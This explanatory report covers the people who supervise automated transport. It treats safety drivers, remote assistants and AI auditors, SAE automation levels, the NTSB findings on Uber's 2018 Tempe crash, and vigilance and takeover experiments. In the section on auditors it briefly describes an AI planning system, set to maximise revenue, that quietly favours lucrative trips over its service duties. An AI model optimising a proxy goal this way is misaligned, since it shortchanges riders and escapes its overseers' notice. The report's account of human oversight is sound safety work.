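# The people who supervise automated transport: safety drivers, safety monitors, remote assistants and AI auditors

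## Who still watches when AI drives or plans

Automated transport covers self-driving vehicles and AI systems that plan services, such as software that draws up school bus routes. People supervise both. Some sit in the vehicle and watch the road. Others help it from an office that may be on another continent, or check its records afterwards to see whether it did what its owner believes it did. Companies and countries use different names for these jobs, and the jobs differ in what people can see, how quickly they must act and which controls they can reach.

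### One trip by robotaxi

A passenger in an American city orders a ride from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and the car arrives with nobody in the driving seat. Its automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, performs the whole dynamic driving task, which means steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. It does this within set conditions, without a person having to watch. Partway through the trip, the car stops for an object in its lane that looks too big to drive over. A person in an assistance centre looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. The bag example comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind much of the field's vocabulary.

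Other people also contribute to the trip's safety. Someone at the depot checked that the car was ready, and a dispatcher put it into service by engaging the ADS, perhaps along with many other cars. Mechanics maintain it. The passenger may be able to demand a stop. If there is a crash, Waymo's Event Response Team deals with the emergency services. Long before the trip, test staff sat behind the wheel while the company developed the system, and after a crash an auditor may examine what the company recorded and reported. For *Autonomous Trucking*, D'Agostino and Fuller (2026) reviewed research and interviewed experts about goods transport, and they expect people to keep doing similar work there before the drive, in the vehicle and at a distance.

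During most of the robotaxi trip, though, nobody is watching the road for the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. They respond when the ADS sends a request, and the ADS can use or reject their advice. *Advice, not control* rejects the comparison with airline dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish. In February 2026, about 70 of these agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, a ratio that would make little sense if the agents' job were to watch them.

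### The roles

A safety driver sits in the driving seat of an automated vehicle, watches it and takes over when needed. Organisers of British trials call this person a "safety operator". The takeover is the moment a person resumes control from the automation. A safety monitor rides in the vehicle, often in the passenger seat, as in Tesla's early robotaxis. The monitor can stop the vehicle but has few or no driving controls.

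A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice from elsewhere while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle directly. The distinction depends on who performs the driving task and has little to do with distance. SAE International classes someone as a remote driver if they stand beside a car and park it by holding down a button on the key fob. Someone thousands of miles away who sends a car a new path around a building site is a remote assistant, because the ADS still steers.

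According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo runs assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and only its US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle. The company maintains that its remote staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Whether a team member who moves a stopped car is a remote driver for that moment depends on whether they steer it or only instruct the ADS to move.

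The difference between remote driving and remote assistance matters partly because of latency, the delay before a remote person sees what happens at the vehicle or before the vehicle receives that person's input. Waymo puts the median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds. A remote driver would have to allow for that delay, but an assistant looking at a stationary car and a bag can ignore it.

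The AI auditor checks whether an AI system works as intended and whether its outputs and records match reality, rules and procedures. The role has the widest reach because it applies as much to planning as to driving. *Skills Move us Forward* (2026), a study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, describes how an AI system that a transport company sets up to maximise revenue may learn that some trips bring in more money than others and begin to favour them at the expense of the rest. This causes no crash and sets off no alarm, so somebody has to compare the results with what the service is supposed to do.

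### Who has to watch at each level of automation

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the person and the system divide the work.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | What the person must do if the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system share it | Person | Drive, at once |
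| 2 | System | Person | Drive, at once |
| 3 | ADS, within set conditions | ADS | Take over on request |
| 4 | ADS, within set conditions | ADS | Nothing |
| 5 | ADS, wherever a typical driver could drive | ADS | Nothing |

The duty to watch ends between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver must supervise the system, monitoring it and correcting its mistakes without waiting for an alert. A Level 3 user may look away but must stay receptive, ready to respond to a request from the automated driving system (ADS) or to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. SAE International compares this to noticing a telephone ring without having been watching it. After making a request, the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds to give the user time to respond. The user need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror, because the loss does not affect how the ADS drives.

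At Level 4, the automated driving system (ADS) responds to its own failures by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, and everyone on board is a passenger. Waymo's cars are at this level, as *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) assumes. Their remote assistants do not change the level, because the ADS keeps driving when it receives advice.

Some people must act for the system to work, such as the Level 2 driver and the Level 3 user, while others watch and may intervene. The safety driver in a Level 4 test car belongs to the second group. SAE International states that a Level 4 system on a test vehicle remains Level 4 even though a test driver has to supervise it, because the level records what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do. This is a reasonable way to classify a product but a poor guide to who keeps a prototype from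 hitting somebody. A system on test may not yet do what its designers intend, and when it doesn't, only the safety driver can intervene. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had one safety driver on board.

The International Transport Forum describes the safety driver as a "human on the loop", someone who oversees the system and steps in if necessary. People "in the loop" take part continuously, while people "out of the loop" take part only in exceptional cases. These terms describe the safety driver's role better than the levels of automation do.

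Safety monitors are harder to classify under SAE International's five categories of human user: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user (the person on call at Level 3), dispatcher and remote assistant. A monitor in the passenger seat with a stop button has about as much control over the car as a passenger who can pull an emergency lever, but has a driver's duty to keep watching.

Removing the driver from the car also leaves more responsibility with the people who remain. *Remote Backseat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the office of Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that a driverless vehicle needs far more rigorous safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup behind the wheel. Markey had questioned seven American companies about the practice. The argument seems right as far as it goes, because a safety driver can catch bad remote advice that a passenger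 in the back seat mostly cannot.

### What supervisors need to know

A study by Tali Arkushin, Camille Combe and Philippe Crist, staff at the International Transport Forum, sorts jobs into three groups by how AI affects them. It came out of a February 2025 roundtable on AI and transport skills held by the Forum, which is administratively part of the OECD. The roundtable had 52 registered participants and observers from 25 countries. "Legacy" occupations, such as cleaning and maintenance, change little. "Retooled" jobs, which include safety drivers, safety monitors and fleet managers, keep their title and core responsibilities but require different skills. "Frontier" jobs, such as AI auditors and the engineers who write algorithms for automated vehicles, exist because of the technology.

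"Retooled" is an odd description of a safety driver. A bus driver who becomes one keeps the seat and the knowledge of the road, but the core of the job changes from driving to watching something else drive. Nor are the groups watertight, since transport planners appear among both the retooled and the legacy jobs. The classification has practical consequences all the same. The International Transport Forum expects retooled workers to learn largely through adult education and on the job, and an employer could take that to mean that a licensed driver needs only a short extra course. The authors would not agree. They warn that short courses are often too little for complex skills, and they place safety drivers high on their ladder of AI knowledge, which has five rungs:

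- Awareness is knowing whether, when and where AI is in use.
- Literacy is a general grasp of how AI systems work, what kinds there are, and their benefits and risks. The European Union's AI Act obliges companies that provide or deploy AI to take measures to give their staff enough of it.
- Competency is the ability to use existing AI tools for routine tasks, choose a suitable one and judge what it produces.
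- Proficiency is the ability to design work around AI, and to adapt the work when the AI fails.
- The developer can design, build and deploy AI systems, and find and mend their faults.

The paper places safety drivers at the proficiency level because they need "far more than standard driving skills": they must respond safely when the system makes a faulty decision. Without training for this, they may face both danger and stress. Their placement depends entirely on this need to handle failures. The rest of proficiency is about redesigning tasks and workflows, which safety drivers don't do, and a planner could do much of it without ever having to correct a machine in traffic. Like other proficient workers, safety drivers need both the skills of the old occupation and those of overseeing an AI system.

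Auditors need more AI expertise than most, at proficiency level or above, and a solid understanding of compliance so that they can tell whether a system follows established procedures. The Forum compares them with transport contract managers, who need more legal knowledge but only basic AI skills. It also expects auditors to need mathematics and data science to spot discrepancies in the data that AI systems supply.

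The study also groups the critical skills that a transport system must keep in case AI fails under understand, act and fix. Understanding means anticipating when a system may fail, or recognising that it is failing. In the study's example, a safety driver who knows that a vehicle perceives the road only through cameras can expect it to perform worse in fog and be ready before anything goes wrong. This skill comes partly from experience on the job and partly from knowing how the system works. An experienced ordinary driver would also slow down in fog, but would have no particular reason to suspect that one automated vehicle copes with it worse than another.

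Acting means taking control, which requires the skills of the original task and, the Forum adds, regular practice, since skills fade without use. The person taking over also needs to know what the system was doing and where it failed. Recommended preparation includes incident playbooks, which are agreed procedures for who does what when an AI system breaks down. Fixing means diagnosing the fault and removing it through audits, code changes and testing before deployment. A safety driver needs the first two abilities and can leave repairs to engineers. Remote assistants also need those two, but they must understand the scene from camera images and act by giving advice.

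### The part of the work that automation leaves to people

Researchers who study industrial work have long asked why the supervisor's share of a task should be difficult when the machine does so much. In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of task, which the International Transport Forum applies to transport. Skill-based tasks take hardly any conscious thought, such as steering back when the car drifts towards the lane marking. Rule-based tasks require the driver to recognise a situation and apply a known procedure, such as treating a junction where the traffic lights have failed as an all-way stop. Knowledge-based tasks arise when neither practice nor a known procedure is enough. If a tree has come down across the road with a cable caught in its branches, and other cars are closing in from behind, the driver has to reason about what is dangerous and what might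 work.

According to the Forum's paper, AI tends to do well at skill-based and rule-based tasks, which are structured and routine, while knowledge-based tasks are harder and riskier to automate fully. The paper adds that this boundary moves as AI improves. For now, the distinction fits the bag in the road fairly well. The ADS could brake for the object and wait, but a person had to work out what it was.

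In a moving car, the safety driver takes over by turning the wheel, which is a skill-based task, but deciding to turn it often requires more than skill. The driver has to judge from outside the system whether it has detected the cyclist ahead and is about to brake, or has missed the cyclist. The driver may have only a second or two to decide, about as long as a practised reflex takes.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument in "Ironies of Automation", also in 1983, drawing largely on industrial plants. Designers automate, she wrote, because they regard the human operator as unreliable, yet they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. People cannot keep up effective attention for much more than half an hour when very little happens, and they are poorly placed to judge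 a machine installed because it does the job better than they do. Taking over is also hard, because the operator has had little recent practice and may have only a hazy picture of what led up to the failure, and because a situation that defeats the automation is likely to demand more skill than usual. The systems that fail least often may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

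In a 2022 survey used by the International Transport Forum, experts rated operations monitoring, which means watching gauges and displays to check that a machine works properly, among the most automatable skills. The Forum still advises authorities to keep people practised in safety-critical work, even where AI performs well, so that someone can carry on if it fails.

Level 4 automation is in a sense the engineers' answer to Bainbridge. Because people cannot watch well for hours and then suddenly take over, the vehicle should be able to stop itself without help from anyone inside. This is a good solution for a finished vehicle, at least in emergencies where stopping is safe. It does not help the safety driver of an unfinished vehicle, who has exactly the job she described. Her point about leftover work also still applies, because remote assistants get the requests that the ADS could not resolve.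 The assistant has not been following the trip and has to work out from the cameras why the car has stopped and what it should do next.

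## A test driver alone: the Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

Rafaela Vasquez had the kind of job that Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to. She was a safety driver for Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing an automated driving system (ADS). At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, she was alone in a modified Volvo XC90 SUV while the ADS drove it around a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any marked crossing. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her, but Vasquez was unhurt.

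The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, finished its inquiry twenty months later. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually detailed because the car had recorded what its sensors detected, how the software interpreted it and, on an inward-facing camera, where the safety driver was looking.

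### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In this table, the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds come from the NTSB, and the others are calculated from the speeds the car recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
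| 5.2 | about 100 m | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | about 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | about 72 to 52 m | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | about 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | about 48 m | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | about 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the ADS plans to steer round it |
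| 1.2 | about 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | about 3.5 m | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the ADS plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | about 0.35 m | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its type. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Neither assumption fits a person walking across the road. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown which way she was going. It could predict that someone would cross away from a marked crossing only if it had kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

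The ADS did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called "action suppression", into its response to emergencies, meaning situations that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. During the delay, the ADS withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the safety driver took over first. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist, a reasonable concern with an immature system. But the ADS gave no alert when the delay began, so the safety driver had to notice the emergency without help.

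After the one-second delay, the ADS would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, without trying to make the impact less severe. Vasquez got the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. When the delay began, the car had been about 22 metres away, roughly the distance it needed to stop under full braking on that road.

The Volvo also had emergency braking from the factory, which switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. In the simulation, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system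 and assumed ideal sensors, but the British organisation Thatcham Research also restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

The car's failure to warn Vasquez may have mattered as much as its failure to brake. The car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and an alert then would have left her a little over a second to look up and start braking.

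### How long an attentive driver had

Four days after the crash, Tempe police drove the same car towards the site at night, where an officer in dark clothes stood holding a bicycle. The officer at the wheel could see her from 194 metres, a distance a car covers in about ten seconds at 44 miles an hour. The test suggests that the street lighting was good enough, but the car was moving at 5 miles an hour and its driver knew somebody was there.

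The car was leaving a bend when its radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a bend do not usually scan outside their lane. The NTSB therefore accepted that even an attentive driver might not have seen her until the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact, when she had just entered the lane beside the car's. It calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. Counting from the first radar detection, the driver would have had 3.5 seconds to brake fully.

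These figures look conservative. Full braking from that speed takes about 22 metres, which leaves about 52 metres of the straight, or 2.6 seconds, to start braking. The car also might not have needed to stop, because slowing down would have given Herzberg more time to cross.

Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, when the car was about 18 metres from Herzberg. She began to steer left 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

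### What the safety driver was doing

Before the trip, Vasquez had put her own phone at the bottom of the centre console. Her streaming account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, which covers the entire drive. The NTSB found that she looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance of the trip came on the previous lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue. It lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at the 45-mile-an-hour limit travels more than 500 metres.

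She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet through which safety drivers communicated with the ADS. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes.

Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times with the ADS driving, and Uber's test fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. She knew her instructions, which were to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, intervene in emergencies and note unusual events on the tablet. Uber prohibited phone use and could dismiss operators for it.

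The training lasted at least three weeks and included classroom teaching, a closed course and supervised driving on public roads. On the closed course, trainees practised looking out for people crossing away from marked crossings, with motorised dummies as the pedestrians. Vasquez and other safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met such people on the road. Uber was therefore training its drivers to expect a kind of pedestrian that its software largely did not provide for, which could be a sensible division of labour in a test programme as long as the driver was watching the road.

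The NTSB ruled out her licence, experience and knowledge of the ADS as factors, as well as fatigue and intoxication, although nobody tested her for drugs or alcohol. Uber had never reprimanded her. It had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017, judged on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measures attention to the road.

### How Uber came to rely on one person

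When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber sent out two people in each test car. One sat in the driving seat, ready to take over, and the other sat alongside and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October that year, the company gave both jobs to one person, a change it told the NTSB allowed it to put more test cars on the road. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made the recording simpler. Vasquez, who had started as the person with the laptop, switched to training for the combined job on 25 October.

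The NTSB acknowledged that the tablet made the work easier. But the safety driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use it, and nobody else was there to watch the road when she did. The NTSB also thought that a colleague would have reminded her of her duties. She streamed a television show for 40 minutes, which she probably would not have done with a co-worker in the next seat.

The inward-facing cameras could have made up for part of this loss, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Uber's Tempe centre had 16 supervisors and 254 safety drivers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the supervisors caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, so it knew about the problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at footage of Vasquez before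 the crash. Uber also encouraged staff to report each other's violations, but this can hardly have worked as well once they were driving alone.

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. The rule on phone use was part of a longer booklet, and employees did not sign it separately. They could drive for up to 10 hours and had to take a break only after four and a half hours.

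According to the NTSB, Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency and had no effective countermeasures. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Research in several industries has found that people get worse at detecting a system's failures when those failures are rare. A company should therefore expect its safety drivers to need more supervision as its software improves. In a statement added to the findings, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, accused Uber's managers of complacency too, since they had removed the second person when everything seemed to be going well.

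### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Two people rode in each car again. The one in the driving seat only had to watch and take over if needed, while the passenger recorded events and acted as a second observer. If the safety driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also gave safety drivers more training, limited their time in the driving seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and set up a separate safety department run by people with long experience in the field.

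The engineers changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. They removed the one-second delay, and the ADS would now brake hard even if it could only reduce the severity of a crash. They also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. They had disabled it because of a conflict with Uber's system, which they solved in less than a year by moving Uber's radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised Herzberg at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

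The NTSB gave qualified approval, finding that the second person and the live monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight.

### The dispute over blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, because tests had found enough methamphetamine in her blood to strongly indicate impairment. Another factor was Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as the state required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person on board.

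In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green accepts almost all of the NTSB's analysis but calls its ordering of the causes "nothing short of astonishing". He argues that if people normally lose vigilance when they watch a reliable machine, then Vasquez's circumstances led her to behave as she did, and those who created the circumstances caused the crash. In his view Uber was better placed to prevent the death, because it had ample time, large resources and a well-known body of research, while Vasquez had a few seconds. Green suspects that investigators use "probable cause" for whatever happened last before a crash, which tends to single out the person at the controls. He also doubts that watching the road would have been enough to prevent the death, because people respond more slowly after passively supervising a car than after driving it.

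According to Green, Vasquez maintained that she had been using the messaging app Slack for work. Green thinks the disagreement over Slack and the television show matters little compared with why she felt safe looking away.

Green seems to be right about prevention. Telling safety drivers to concentrate harder would do little to prevent a lapse that the NTSB considered a typical effect of automation. The NTSB's recommendations reflect this, since it addressed all six to organisations rather than to safety drivers.

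However, Green's claim that Vasquez's behaviour was inevitable goes too far. Setting up a forbidden phone before the drive is different from losing concentration during a dull lap. Uber's few checks found 18 violations, which suggests that Vasquez was not unusual, but there were too few checks to show how many of her colleagues did the same. Green also criticises the ADS because it did not request a takeover in time, which a Level 3 system should do. But Uber had not promised its safety drivers such a request in an emergency, and had told them to intervene on their own judgement.

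He treats Herzberg differently from Vasquez. He thinks Herzberg's behaviour was probably the major cause of the crash, because she could have waited for a gap in the traffic. But if a company must plan for safety drivers whose attention drifts, it must also plan for people who cross the road in the wrong place, as Uber's own training did.

The NTSB does not formally assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages. Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, but prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, recounts. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her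 to three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. The plea agreement allowed the felony to become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

The law journal article raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when an automated vehicle endangers others. The safety driver in Tempe would have had two seconds or more to respond if she had been watching the road, so she did not need to react instantly. It was harder to keep watching the road lap after lap.

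### Which recommendations took effect

The NTSB's recommendation to Uber was to complete a safety management system, a company-wide method of finding and controlling risks, and Uber did so. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, discussed the recommendation in an interview with Aurora (2021), the self-driving company that had by then bought Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The NTSB had closed the recommendation with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action", which it had given to only five other highway recommendations since 2010.

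The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, also did what the NTSB asked by telling the states about the crash and encouraging them to review companies' plans for managing inattentive safety drivers before permitting tests. The NTSB (2023) classed this as "Closed—Acceptable Action". The association cannot require such reviews, so the closure does not mean that the states adopted them. Pennsylvania had already issued guidance in July 2018, partly because of the Tempe crash. It called for either a second person or enhanced training for a lone safety driver in tests above 25 miles an hour. Compliance was voluntary, but by late 2019 all the developers testing there had two people in each car.

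The NTSB recommended that Arizona require similar plans and have experts review them before issuing permits. Arizona had not done so by November 2019. The NTSB's undated summary, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, gives closing dates for the recommendations to Uber and the association but none for Arizona's.

The other two recommendations went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The NTSB wanted it to require every company testing an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and to check these assessments for adequate safeguards, including monitoring of safety drivers' attention. NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. In 2023 the NTSB rated both responses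 unacceptable, and NHTSA's undated list of open recommendations includes both recommendations.

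## What experiments show about watching an automated vehicle

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash, had a phone within reach, so her case cannot show how well she would have watched the road without one. Experimenters can take the phone away, give dozens of people the same road, automation and hazard, and count how many respond in time.

### Forty minutes of looking for hazards

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether people supervising a self-driving car get worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch. Psychologists have studied this effect, called the vigilance decrement, since Norman Mackworth's work on radar operators in the 1940s. Participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes while a simulated car drove itself. Their detection rate "declined precipitously" during the drive, and they reacted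 more slowly to the hazards they did notice. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

The same researchers later ran a version with 60 licensed drivers, whose average age was just under 20. The participants handed in their phones and watches, and nobody told them exactly how long the drive would last. Each sat in front of three screens showing a straight rural road in fog as the car travelled at 60 miles an hour. Every two or four seconds, a stationary car came into view at a junction for about a third of a second. Roughly one in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the participant's lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one. They detected the most in the first ten minutes and fewer in every later ten-minute period. They also became worse at telling dangerous cars from harmless ones, so a growing reluctance to press the button cannot fully explain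 the decline.

Researchers disagree about what causes this decline. Some attribute it to underload, meaning that people have so little to do that their attention wanders. Others attribute it to overload, meaning that watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than it recovers. The later experiment gave some support to overload, because people missed more hazards when cars appeared more often or on an unpredictable side of the road. But if overload were the cause, these harder conditions should also have steepened the decline over time, and they did not do so significantly. Employers might keep safety drivers alert by giving them extra duties if the problem is underload, but if it is overload, extra duties would make things worse and shorter stints would be a better remedy.

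The size of the decline probably does not carry over to real roads. Participants in the later experiment met a hazard every 38 or 75 seconds on average, far more often than a safety driver in a mature test car would, and nothing happened if they missed one. A real pedestrian also usually stays in view for longer than a third of a second. Still, the participants had no distractions and knew that the car could not detect the hazards, so automation complacency is a poor explanation for their results, and even someone who checks conscientiously can suffer a vigilance decrement.

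### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track study at Volvo Cars. The 106 drivers were all company employees, but none worked as a test driver or on developing automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car at about 70 kilometres an hour, with almost no errors. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to respond. The obstacle had also been briefly visible from a bend, 14 seconds before the car reached it.

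| Experiment | Participants | Preparation | Reminders | Did the car brake by itself? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short instruction to supervise | None | Yes | 6 steered away, only one of them before the car braked |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the driver's duties and the car's limits | To watch the road | No | 5 hit the bag |
| 3 | 60 | Half an hour of teaching, with videos of risky situations | To watch the road; for half the group, also to hold the wheel | No | 16 hit the inflatable car or the bag |

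Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers in the first experiment looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once. The longest glance lasted 39.6 seconds, and the driver spent it looking at the centre of the steering wheel. Vasquez's longest glance on the night of the crash lasted 26.5 seconds. Another participant in the experiment was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

Reminders largely stopped drivers from looking away for long periods. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) in the second and third experiments crashed. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to, a difference well within chance.

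Eleven of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. In the second, one driver had been about to steer around the bag but thought the car would do it. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver expects the automation to handle something it cannot. They compare it to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. But they gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been looking for a reason why they had done nothing.

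The study's subtitle, "Incorrect Prediction Despite Eyes on Threat and Hands on Wheel", slightly oversimplifies the results. In the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash, so inattention probably contributed to some of the collisions. The participants also knew that they were in an experiment, with a backup driver on board and no other traffic, and some said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. More of them might have braked on a public road. The 28 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often real supervisors would crash, but the experiments show that a driver can look at an obstacle, with both hands on the wheel, and wait for the car to act.

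### What gaze-tracking cameras can catch

Inattention is easiest to detect when the supervisor isn't looking at the road. A camera pointed at the driver's face can detect closed eyes and long glances away from the road, and an alarm can then bring the driver's attention back. Uber installed such a system after the Tempe crash.

Gaze-tracking cameras measure where the eyes point, which is only indirect evidence of what a person has taken in. They are much less useful when someone looks at a hazard without noticing it. In the third Volvo experiment, six of the drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle until the car in front swerved, and a seventh was unsure. Video showed that all seven had been looking towards it when it was visible from the bend. Their memories may be unreliable, but a gaze-tracking camera would have recorded all seven as attentive.

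A camera that monitors the driver's gaze doesn't help if the driver notices a hazard but expects the vehicle to cope, because the driver is already looking in the right place. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a similar gap between looking and acting. There was little reliable difference between manual drivers and those using hands-off Level 2 automation in how soon they first looked at a hazard, but the drivers using automation began to brake or steer significantly later, with less time left before a collision.

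Unlike where drivers look, taking hold of the wheel is a sign that they are preparing to act, but only if they do it voluntarily. In the second Volvo experiment, all 11 drivers who avoided the bag took hold of the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the five who hit it did. In the third, most of the people in the hands-on group who crashed were already holding the wheel, but only because the system had reminded them to.

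### Why an average takeover time misleads

Much of the research on takeovers concerns Level 3 vehicles, whose users may look away until the system asks them to drive. Researchers measure the time from that request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of its travel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found no single takeover time that fits all situations. In one set of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiled 520 results from 129 studies, which averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

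Each of those 520 results is the average for a group of participants, so some individuals must have been slower. Takeover times cannot fall below zero but can be very long, so their distribution has a long tail on the slow side. Suppose that nine of ten drivers take over in two seconds and the tenth takes 12. Their average is three seconds, but a system that gives everyone five seconds' notice would still give the tenth driver too little time, and that driver is the one most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020) write in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that "collisions are outliers" in the distribution of takeover times.

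Zhang and colleagues also found that the average and the spread of takeover times rise together, so drivers tend to be less predictable as a group in conditions that slow the typical driver. People took over more slowly when they were holding a device or doing another task that required their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. Speed is only part of a successful takeover. *Highly automated driving* examined who avoids a collision after a takeover and found that working memory was the best predictor, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

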